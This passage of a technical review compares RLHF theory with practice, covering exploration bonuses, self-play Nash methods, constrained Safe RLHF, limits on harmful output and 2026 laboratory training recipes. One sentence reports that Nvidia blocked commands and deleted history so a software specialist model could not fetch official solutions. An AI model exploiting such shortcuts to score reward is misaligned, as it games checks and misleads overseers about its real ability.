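| Bonus weight $\alpha$ | Set by a formula that includes coverability | 0.00001, then 0.000005, then 0 |
| Training | Exact minimum of the loss | Two epochs of gradient steps |

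Xie and colleagues state that the guarantee still holds with larger batches and fewer rounds. But they warn that drawing both responses from the current policy, as their experiment does, can prevent exploration when $\beta$ is small. The bonus had a weight of zero in the last round, so it could affect the final model only through the earlier models and the data they generated.

The experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The baseline used the same set-up with $\alpha = 0$, so it isolates the bonus.

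| | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO after three rounds | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO after three rounds | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |

XPO leads by 2.0 and 2.3 points on the two chat benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues report that a different random seed can change these win rates by 3 to 4 points. Their proof that online DPO can fail requires $\beta$ below about 0.087, but the experiment used $\beta = 0.1$, so the experiment doesn't test the case in which the theory predicts a large advantage.

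### Uncertainty replaced by best-of-eight

An earlier method, from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* by Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), uses a second policy to explore. The main policy maximises the fitted reward minus a KL penalty, and each comparison pairs one of its responses with one from the second policy. The second policy maximises uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two policies, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the main policy.

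For linear rewards, this uncertainty can be computed with a formula. Suppose that 100 past comparisons were between responses that differed by one unit in one feature, and a single comparison was between responses that differed by one unit in another. The uncertainty about the reward for another one-unit difference is proportional to $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ for the first feature and 1 for the second. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues uses a similar measure to avoid uncertain responses, whereas here the second policy is chosen to favor them.

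The theorem doesn't require stored data with good coverage, but it does require a great deal of new data. With 4,096 features (a common width for the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model), a weight vector of length at most 1 and a target error of 0.1, it requires about 44,000 rounds of 10.6 million comparisons each, ignoring constants, while the experiments had three rounds.

No such formula exists for a neural network, so Xiong and colleagues substituted simpler second policies. When training a 3-billion-parameter model, they used the initial model as the second policy. A separate theorem allows this choice if the stored comparisons cover the best policy well, but they didn't measure this coverage. Their method used 25,000 stored comparisons and 52,000 new ones, while ordinary DPO used all 77,000 stored comparisons. The 13-billion-parameter reward model that supplied the labels was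 also used to score the trained policies. The average score was 2.67 for their method and 2.15 for DPO. On prompts from a different dataset, the averages were 2.46 and 1.71.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the second policy was the main policy with best-of-eight sampling. It stays close to the main policy, with a KL divergence of at most 1.2. But it selects for high reward instead of uncertainty, and may never choose a response whose reward is uncertain. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.17%, well above offline DPO's. The win rate reached 34.79% with a stronger reward model and more prompts.

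The first experiment is good evidence that fresh comparisons help, because both methods used the same number of labels. Neither experiment computed the uncertainty bonus, so they don't show whether deliberate exploration would help further.

### Alignment as a game

When preferences are circular, no single response is best. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. Game-based methods are designed to find a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Here the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

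Self-play methods approach the equilibrium by having the policy compete with itself:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_t(x,y)/\eta}$$

where $r_t(x,y)$ is the share of comparisons that response $y$ wins against the current policy, and a larger $\eta$ makes the steps smaller. The guarantee applies to an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. The table, with $\eta = 0.1$, shows why it doesn't apply to the last one.

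| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate of its strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 71% |
| Round 3 | 4.9% | 0.3% | 94.7% | 77% |
| Round 6 | 0.004% | 94.8% | 5.2% | 77% |
| Mixture of rounds 1 to 6 | 22.4% | 26.4% | 51.3% | 59% |
| Equilibrium | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |

Each policy shifts towards whatever beats the one before it, so the policies spiral away from the equilibrium. Each new policy beats its predecessor more than half the time, yet the first beats the sixth 69% of the time. When preferences are circular, therefore, even a guarantee that each update improves on the last policy doesn't ensure progress over several updates.

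To use the mixture, developers would have to store every policy and draw one at random for each response. If they drew one policy and kept it, its strongest opponent could exploit it. Choosing the checkpoint that does best on a test set doesn't solve this problem either. The third policy wins 78% of comparisons with an opponent that always gives A, and loses 77% with one that always gives B.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduces Nash-MD, which avoids the mixture by pulling the policy back towards the reference model in every round. Its last policy converges, but to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty. If the reference model is the first policy in the table and the penalty strength is 0.1, that equilibrium gives A 47%, B 12% and C 41% of the time, and an opponent that always gives C beats it 61% of the time. The proof covers policies stored as tables of probabilities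 and, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), assumes that the preference model is known. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers instead ran policy-gradient algorithms inspired by Nash-MD.

Stored data must also cover more when preferences can be circular. Huang and colleagues, who proposed χPO, prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for general preferences. Suppose A and B tie, the reference model gives each half the time, and C never appears in the data. In one world, C beats B every time but beats A only 40% of the time, so always giving A is an equilibrium. In the other, A and B are swapped. The data cover the equilibrium equally well in both worlds but can't distinguish them, and even the safest policy can lose 57% of the time. Neither world is possible under the Bradley-Terry model, because responses that tie must do equally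 well against C.

Huang and colleagues' iterative version of χPO, which uses self-play, has a guarantee. This guarantee requires more coverage than a single-policy guarantee does, but much less than global coverage.

### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a self-play algorithm that converges to the equilibrium on average, then a practical version that resembles repeated rounds of DPO.

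| Step | Proved version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Every response equally likely | A trained model |
| Value of a response | Exact win rate against the current policy | A stronger model's score, given alongside a few other responses |
| Training target | The probability $\sigma(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2))$ | The higher-scoring response always wins |
| Pairs used | All sampled pairs | Pairs with a large difference in score, plus some from earlier rounds |
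| Policy returned | Even mixture of all rounds | Best checkpoint on validation data |

The change to the training target needs the most justification. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target in the proof is never above 73%, but the practical loss treats it as 100%. Rosset and colleagues note that multiplying the rewards and $\eta$ by the same constant raises the target without changing the ideal update. If two win rates differ by 0.5, the constant must be about 9 for the target to reach 99%. A larger constant weakens their bound on the error of each update, so they use only pairs with a large difference in win rate, for which a smaller constant is enough.

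Scores also remove the original reason for treating alignment as a game, because they can't record circular preferences.

The practical version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, November 2026) reports an independent reimplementation, based on runs from 2024. Three rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o supplied the scores and an extra answer for each prompt, and it also judged the evaluation, so part of the gain may come from the models learning to write like GPT-4o.

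Their ablations on the Llama model come close to testing the substitutions. The "teacher" in the table is GPT-4o.

| Change to the method | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (5 samples per prompt) | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| 1, 3 or 7 samples per prompt | 44.2% to 46.0% | 38.8% to 41.4% |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Teacher's answer always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% |
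| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% |
| Minimum score difference from 1 to 5 | 36.6% to 39.0% | 41.0% to 43.5% |

The results in the last row come from separate training software, so they can be compared only with each other. The run without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint, but it also scored 9.9 points below a matched run on the length-adjusted measure.

More samples and a larger score difference had little effect, although the first should improve the estimate of the win rate and the second should bring the training target closer to 100%. The teacher's answers and the earlier pairs, which the convergence proof doesn't require, mattered more on the length-adjusted measure. But the unadjusted win rates barely changed, and the full method wrote much longer responses than the others with low adjusted scores, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment for length.

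These ablations don't settle whether the approximations matter. Raising the minimum score difference from 1 to 5 also cut the number of training pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, and every run in this series set a minimum. Rosset and colleagues had found that filtering pairs by score difference helped. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once and did not evaluate the mixture of policies or test circular preferences.

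### A constant in place of a sum

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduces SPPO, which fits the self-play update by regression. The exact update has its own $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, and SPPO replaces the logarithm of that sum with a constant. The policy then learns to match

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(r_t(x,y) - \frac12\Big)$$

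In the first round of the circular example, this formula gives target probabilities of 80% for A, 1.2% for B and 81.7% for C. They add up to 163%, so no policy can match them all. The error is smaller when $\eta$ is larger or the win rates are closer to one half. According to the paper, the constant helps only when it is close to the exact value, and the regression needs a sufficiently expressive model and data that cover the possible inputs well.

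SPPO also estimates win rates from a few samples, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, using labels from an existing preference model. The paper reports that SPPO did better than DPO and IPO on several benchmarks. *S-SPPO* (2026) points out that how far these estimated win rates are from one half may not reflect how different the two responses are, so it adjusts the margin according to how similar the responses are in meaning. This may improve the training signal, but it doesn't correct the error from the constant.

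*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the gap between tables and trained models more directly by analysing policies with adjustable parameters. It proves that, with high probability, the last policy converges, so no mixture of policies is needed. Its analysis of simple self-play revealed a possible instability, so it adds a stabilising step to each update. For language models, it still uses a "more practical version" of the algorithm.

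## Can training guarantee that a limit on harmful output is kept?

Theorists have proved that training can bring average harm down to a set limit, but the proofs cover only idealised algorithms. Even when the average is within the limit, individual responses can still be harmful. In the clearest comparison of theory with measurement, a method with a guarantee was run in approximate form, and it broke its limits far more than simpler methods that had no guarantee.

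### A multiplier that adjusts itself

Constrained training scores each response twice, with a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J_R$ among those whose expected cost $J_C$ is at most $d$. The usual approach combines the two in one objective, called the Lagrangian:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

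The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. Training repeatedly adds $\alpha(J_C - d)$ to it, where $\alpha$ is a step size, so the multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls, but never below zero, while the policy stays within it. Researchers call such methods primal-dual.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two responses. Response A has a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, but the policy may give A at most 30% of the time. The reference model gives A exactly 30% of the time, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.05. The correct multiplier is 1. At 0.9, the best policy gives A 76% of the time, and at 1.1 only 5.5% of the time. A small error in the multiplier therefore causes a large change in the policy, which pushes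 the multiplier back the other way, and the two can keep overshooting.

### The simplest failure

Suppose one player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and another chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where neither can gain by moving. If both follow their gradients at the same time with step size $\alpha$, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \alpha x$$

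With a step size of 0.1, a step from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.1). Each step is at right angles to the line from the solution to the current point, so it ends slightly farther from the solution. For a step size of $\alpha$, the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ per step. Here that is about 0.5%, so after 1,000 steps the distance is about 145 times as large ($1.01^{500}$).

An optimistic update replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which is what the next gradient would be if the gradient changed by the same amount again. Whether the players converge depends on which of them use optimistic updates and on whether they update at the same time.

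| How the players update, with step size 0.1 | Distance from the solution after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| At the same time | About 145 times larger |
| In turn | About the same |
| At the same time, both optimistic | About 160 times smaller |
| At the same time, one optimistic | About the same |
| In turn, the second player optimistic | About 150 times smaller |

Older theorems for primal-dual methods usually cover the average over all rounds. With a step size of 0.03, the last point after 1,000 simultaneous steps is 57% farther from the solution than the first, while the average of all the points is only 6% as far from it as the first. As with self-play, a guarantee about the average doesn't help developers who deploy the last policy.

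The danger is smaller for language models than in the $xy$ example, because a KL penalty on the policy damps the spiral. In the example with two responses, Li and colleagues used step sizes of 0.6 and found that ordinary updates did not converge. This agrees with the behavior near the solution, where simultaneous updates increase the error by about 2.3% a step. But updating the policy first, and then the multiplier using the new policy, shrinks the error by about 1.5% a step, even without optimistic updates.

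### What the optimistic theorem proves

Li and colleagues make both updates optimistic. In each round, their algorithm first predicts the next policy and multiplier from the previous round's predictions. It then updates the actual policy against the predicted multiplier, and the actual multiplier against the predicted policy.

Their main theorem assumes that every policy update is exact. Rewards and costs must be bounded, some policy must keep the limit with room to spare, and the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. With suitable step sizes, the last policy $\hat\pi_t$ and multiplier $\hat\lambda_t$ then satisfy

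$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_t) + (\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t)^2 \;\le\; c\,\rho^{\,t}$$

for some constant $c$ and some $\rho$ below 1, where $\pi^*$ and $\lambda^*$ are the solution. This is a real advance on a guarantee for the average, but it doesn't ensure that the policy keeps the limit at any particular round. If costs lie between −1 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 from the solution can have an expected cost up to 0.2 higher. The best policy often sits exactly on the limit, so that difference can be a violation.

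Li and colleagues prove a weaker result for a policy with adjustable parameters. Each policy update is a natural policy gradient step, followed by projection into an allowed set of parameters. The bound has an extra term that approaches $2/(1-\rho)$ times the error introduced in one round, or 200 times that error when $\rho = 0.99$. The last policy gets only within some distance of the best one in its class, and it may settle at a point that violates the limit. The error also depends on $p_{\min}$, which can be no larger than about $10^{-450}$ for the 100-token responses discussed earlier.

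Natural gradient steps reproduce the exact updates if the policy is a table of probabilities. For a neural network, they approximate the updates when the changes are small. Li and colleagues used PPO instead of natural gradient steps in their experiments.

### Safe RLHF as run

The standard method for language models comes from *Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023). They wanted to maximise reward while keeping the "cost" of every possible response, a score for its harmfulness, at or below zero. They considered this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

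The cost model learns from comparisons of which response is more harmful and from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. A positive cost classifies the response as harmful. Training alternates between updating the policy with PPO and updating the logarithm of the multiplier, using a moving average to estimate the current cost. The average includes costs from earlier policies, so the multiplier adjusts late, which can bring back some of the overshooting that alternation removes.

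Li and colleagues tested their method on the same starting model, Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF.

| | Theorem for exact policies | Li and colleagues' experiment | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy update | Exact optimum | PPO | PPO |
| What is optimistic | Policy and multiplier | Multiplier only | Neither |
| Policy learning rate | Not applicable | 0.00005 | 0.00000965 |
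| Multiplier step size | Set from the bound on rewards | 0.5, on the logarithm | 0.01, later 0.04, on the logarithm |
| Guarantee for the last policy | Converges to the optimum | None | None |

The experiment deliberately used large step sizes to make ordinary primal-dual training unstable. If the multiplier is 1 and the average cost is 1 above the limit, a single update raises the multiplier by 1% or 4% in Safe RLHF and by 65% in the experiment. With these large steps, the optimistic version kept the limit, while the ordinary one ended with worse safety and lower reward. This is good evidence that the optimistic version tolerates large steps better, but it doesn't show an advantage at Safe RLHF's settings. The reward and cost models used in training also scored the final responses, so the scores aren't an independent check.

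In practice, three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of responses that people labelled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%, on a test set that included many prompts designed to elicit harm. Each round also brought new comparisons, and Dai and colleagues added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the reduction can't be attributed to the multiplier alone. To test the multiplier's contribution more directly, they trained with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low weights reduced harmlessness, and very high weights reduced helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results inferior to those with the adaptive multiplier.

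*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for models that also process images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead proposes a fixed penalty, which avoids the overshooting because there is no multiplier to adjust. In benchmarks from OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which documents a software library for safe reinforcement learning, PPO with an ordinary multiplier oscillated widely. The extremes were markedly smaller with a PID controller, a method from control engineering that responds to the latest violation and how fast it is changing as well as to accumulated violations. An optimistic multiplier is closely related because, ignoring the floor at zero, its value reflects the sum of all past violations plus an extra contribution from the latest one.

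### A guarantee that did not carry over

Constrained policy optimization, a trust-region method from 2017, aims to keep the limit throughout training. (It is unrelated to constrained preference optimization, the modified DPO discussed earlier.) Each update maximises estimated reward, subject to the limit on estimated cost and a cap $\delta$ on the average KL divergence from the old policy. The method calculates a new multiplier for every update instead of adjusting the previous one. If the update is solved exactly, *Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that

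$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest amount, in any situation, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost.

The paper's experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so the excess could be as large as $5{,}629\,\epsilon_C$. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200, so the bound rules nothing out unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.036. The limits in the experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. Guaranteeing an excess below 10 would require an $\epsilon_C$ below 0.0018.

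The version tested in the experiments replaces the reward and cost estimates with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It then shortens the step until sampled estimates satisfy the constraints, and takes a recovery step if the policy is already too far over the limit. On five tasks with simulated robots, this version stayed close to the limit, while a primal-dual method often overshot or undershot it. In most of the tasks, both methods had an added safety margin because the cost included a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state.

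Two years later, Ray, Achiam (first author of the 2017 paper) and Amodei reported the opposite result in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has 18 constrained tasks in which one of three simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. They set the limit at 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode and trained each method three times per task. In the table, "Lagrangian" marks methods with an adaptive multiplier. All figures are relative to unconstrained PPO, and violation measures how far the final cost exceeds the limit.

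| Method | Return | Violation | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

On a task where PPO averaged 125 unsafe steps per episode, a violation of 0.59 would mean about 84 unsafe steps, compared with 27 or 28 for the Lagrangian methods.

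The Lagrangian methods were safer partly because the robots they trained did very little. With the four-legged robot, the hardest to control, these methods had returns of only 0.00 and 0.05. But inactivity doesn't explain the whole difference. With the simplest robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.57 and a violation of 0.014, while constrained policy optimization had a return of 1.01 and a violation of 0.35.

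Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the learned safety margin, which had almost fully offset such errors in the 2017 experiments. Later work supports their explanation. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) points out that the method enforces only a linear approximation of the cost constraint. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that no one has analyzed how far the approximate problem differs from the original. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), the method again broke the limit, on all four tasks tested.

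The theorem covers the exact update and the experiments ran a different one, so the measurements don't contradict it. They do show that the guarantee was a poor guide to which method would keep its limit. The Lagrangian methods had no guarantee during training, but they measured the actual cost after each update and kept raising the multiplier while the cost was above the limit.

### How much harm does an average limit permit?

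Suppose a developer exactly meets a limit on the true share of harmful responses. If the model writes 100 million responses a day, the numbers are as follows.

| Limit on the share of harmful responses | Harmful responses permitted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 a day |
| 0.1% | 100,000 a day |
| 0.001% | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 1 every ten days |

Safe RLHF's 2.45% rate of harmful responses was measured on test prompts of a kind ordinary users rarely send, so it doesn't directly give the rate in ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, a service answering 100 million prompts a day would produce about 2,450 harmful responses daily at that rate.

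Safe RLHF limits the average cost that a learned model assigns to responses. This is weaker than limiting the share of harmful responses, because very safe responses can offset very harmful ones. Later training rounds required an average cost of at most −3. The cost model gives a single response with that cost a 4.7% chance of being harmful. But if 80% of responses have a cost of −6 and the other 20% have a cost of 9, the average is also −3, and about one response in five is harmful by the same estimate. The cost model also makes errors. A version trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of test responses correctly, so a policy can satisfy the limit on learned costs while people find more harm than the limit allows.

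The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 50% of attacks. If attacks make up 1% of the training prompts, its overall rate is 0.6%, which satisfies a 1% limit. If attacks make up 10% of the prompts after release, the rate rises to 5.1%, although the model hasn't changed.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two newer methods with stricter limits. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which can prevent very safe responses from offsetting a few very harmful ones in the average.

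Dai and colleagues first proposed a limit on every response, which conflicts with an assumption of the optimistic theorem. The theorem requires the reference model to give every response some probability, including the harmful ones. The trained policy inherits this property, so harmful responses can become extremely rare but never impossible. Blocking them requires a check outside the policy, such as a filter on finished responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, draws the same distinction for physical systems, describing a multiplier as useful for limiting expected cost but not as a hard safety filter. However, a text filter stops only the harmful responses it recognises.

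## What do laboratories actually run?

Most laboratories that published recipes in 2026 ran GRPO or a close variant on responses generated by a slightly older version of the model, and several dropped the KL penalty towards the reference model. Some then used distillation to merge specialised models into one, which the theorems discussed so far don't cover. None of these recipes meets the conditions of the convergence or improvement theorems, although a few details are consistent with the theory.

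### Many specialists, then one model

Nvidia published one of the newest recipes in October. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company trained Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, in four main stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reason, use tools and interpret images.
2. GRPO trains it on many tasks at once, with 16 responses per prompt. Programs check the answers where they can, and reward models score the rest.
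3. After 120 steps, Nvidia branches off copies and trains them as specialists in areas such as software, reasoning, vision and chat.
4. Another copy of the 120-step model, the student, learns from the specialists.

The last stage uses no reward. The student writes a response, and the specialist for that subject computes its own probability for each token. A token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the student's. If the student gives a token 20%, the advantage is 0.69 when the specialist gives it 40% and −1.39 when the specialist gives it 5%.

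Distillation brings a KL penalty back in another form. Write $\pi_S$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the specialist. The student maximises $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)$, and for any reference model

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$ and $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. Its optimum is the specialist, so a student that reached it would copy the specialist's errors too.

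DeepSeek made a similar change. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained specialist models with GRPO, at settings close to those of earlier models. Distillation from more than ten of these specialists then replaced the old stage of mixed reinforcement learning. Nvidia's earlier model also used more than ten teachers, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

The laboratories disagree about how to measure the divergence. Nvidia uses only the token the student sampled, while DeepSeek sums over the whole vocabulary because it found that sampled estimates were noisy and often made training unstable. Suppose the student gives two tokens 50% each and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. The exact divergence is 0.51, but an estimate from a single sampled token is either −0.59 or 1.61.

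Nvidia controls the noise differently, by replacing the specialist in the second part of distillation with a mixture of 20% specialist and 80% current student. No advantage can then fall below $\log 0.8$, or −0.22. Without the mixture, a token to which the student gives a probability of 50% and the specialist one in a million would have an advantage of −13.1. The mixture slows the student's learning but doesn't change the target, because the student matches the mixture only if it matches the specialist.

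Other laboratories have changed the policy update. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) uses CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization), which caps each token's weight instead of removing the token. Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) computes each token's probability ratio directly against the policy that generated the token, then clips that ratio. The table summarises the four recipes.

| Model | Main objective | Treatment of old or interrupted samples | Source of reward |
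|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (October 2026) | GRPO, then distillation | Specialists in software and reasoning learn from responses at most one or two updates old | Tests, answer checks and judge models |
| DeepSeek-V4 (June 2026) | GRPO, then distillation | Interrupted responses resume where they stopped | Rules, tests and the model itself as judge |
| MiniMax-M2 (May 2026) | CISPO | A cap on each token's weight | Task success, good intermediate behavior and speed |
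| GLM-5 (February 2026), agent training | Clipped policy gradient | Clipping against the rollout policy | Software, terminal and search tasks with checkable results |

### The recipes beside the theorems

| What theorems assume | What published recipes do |
|---|---|
| A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model | MiniMax's objective has none |
| Samples from the policy that the update starts from | Nvidia, MiniMax and Zhipu correct for older samples, but only partly |
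| A fixed reward function | DeepSeek trains the judge together with the policy |
| Exact optimisation, or steps small enough for a bound | Laboratories take a limited number of gradient steps |
| The best round, or an average over rounds | Nvidia uses benchmark scores to help choose checkpoints |

DeepSeek's judge is the furthest from the theory. For tasks that no program can check, the policy grades responses against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. The reward function therefore changes during training, and a blind spot in the model can affect both the answer and the grade. Nvidia previously compared the policy's chat responses with one another, but now compares each with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B. A fixed opponent gives a more stable target, but if preferences are circular, the policy that does best against one opponent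 can lose badly to another.

Nvidia sometimes overrides the reward as well. If the video specialist's reasoning is malformed, Nvidia sets the response's advantage to −5. In a group where half the responses are right and half are wrong, the ordinary advantages are 1 and −1.

Choosing a checkpoint resembles choosing the "best round" in a convergence theorem, except that laboratories measure benchmark accuracy instead of the theorem's shortfall. Nvidia found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then fell, so it ran 30 steps weighted towards the subjects that improve early, then 40 steps on the slower ones. It used three benchmarks to choose a specialist model for using image tools. It also used two of them, V* and BabyVision, to evaluate the final model, so those two scores are not fully independent of the training decisions.

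Some departures are fairly minor. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating about 1.5 times as many groups of responses as needed and discarding those in which every response has the same reward. In GRPO, the responses in such groups have zero advantage. If all groups are weighted equally, discarding these makes the average update larger without changing its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, has a bigger effect. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a large group, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets about five times the weight of one that it solves half the time. Training then no longer maximises average accuracy. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a science and mathematics model trained without this division.

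### Training without a KL penalty

Laboratories have given different reasons for removing the KL penalty. ByteDance dropped it in DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization), a 2025 modification of GRPO, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. Aryabhata 2's developers removed it because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of their two H100 processors. Mellum2's loss has no KL term either, and its report calls its changes to GRPO "standard across recent open RL systems".

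One argument for the penalty is that a reward model is accurate only near its training data. This argument is weaker when a program checks the answers, because a test of whether a number is correct works equally well for any response. But such rewards can still be wrong. Nvidia had to delete a project's later history and block commands that could download the official solution so that its software specialist model couldn't find it. The argument still applies in full to chat, where Nvidia and DeepSeek use models as judges.

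Without the penalty, several results described earlier no longer apply. The bound of $2R'/\beta$ on the KL divergence goes to infinity as $\beta$ approaches zero, and so does the optimisation term $e^{-t}/\beta$ in the convergence bound of Nika and colleagues. The best policy no longer has the exponential form that links RLHF to DPO. Instead, it always gives a response with the highest reward, however rare that response is under the reference model.

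DAPO's results don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DAPO scored 50 on AIME 2024 in half the training steps of the previous best method. ByteDance's own ablation, on a 32-billion-parameter model, added DAPO's other changes one at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 score |
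|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses that are cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Uneven clipping | 38 |
| Mild penalty for very long responses | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Discard groups with identical rewards | 50 |

The ablation table has no row for the KL penalty. Uneven clipping raises the AIME score by 2 points, which is less than one of the 30 problems on average.

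*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model moved gradually further from the reference model as the training reward rose. One would expect this drift if useful reasoning requires a large change, but a rising training reward doesn't rule out overoptimization.

In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a response. That term penalized distance from the policy that generated the samples, not from a fixed starting model. The experiment also trained models from scratch and used each batch several times. The result supports keeping successive policies close, but it doesn't show that a penalty for moving away from the starting model is essential. Laboratories try to keep them close with clipping and masks, even when they drop the reference model.

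### Three changes to clipping

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit on probability ratios from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8. ByteDance found that symmetric clipping limits how much the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise and makes responses less varied. If clipping stopped a token exactly at the upper limit in every round, raising its probability from 1% to 50% would take 22 rounds with the old limit and 16 with the new one. The convergence bound for Neural PPO-Clip doesn't contain the clipping range, so it can't be used to choose between the two limits.

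CISPO keeps every token's gradient but caps its weight, whereas PPO and DAPO give a token no gradient once its probability has moved too far in the direction of its advantage. The table shows the weight on a token's gradient under each method. MiniMax writes the cap as $1+\varepsilon$, and the table uses 1.28 for comparison.

| Ratio and sign of advantage | PPO | DAPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25, positive | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
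| 5, positive | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 0.5, negative | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5, negative | 5 | 5 | 1.28 |

The last row shows the case where PPO's clipping leaves very large negative terms in place, a suspected cause of instability. In its 2025 report on an earlier model, MiniMax said it used CISPO because, when advantages were positive, clipping was removing rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which often begin a useful change of direction. MiniMax reported that CISPO matched DAPO's performance in half the training steps.

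MiniMax's report on M2 also describes training stability as bounding the variance of updates "to ensure monotonic improvement and convergence". Low variance doesn't ensure either, because a biased gradient can have low variance and still point in the wrong direction every time. When CISPO reduces a weight from 5 to 1.28, it removes about three quarters of that token's contribution, which makes the gradient less noisy but biased.

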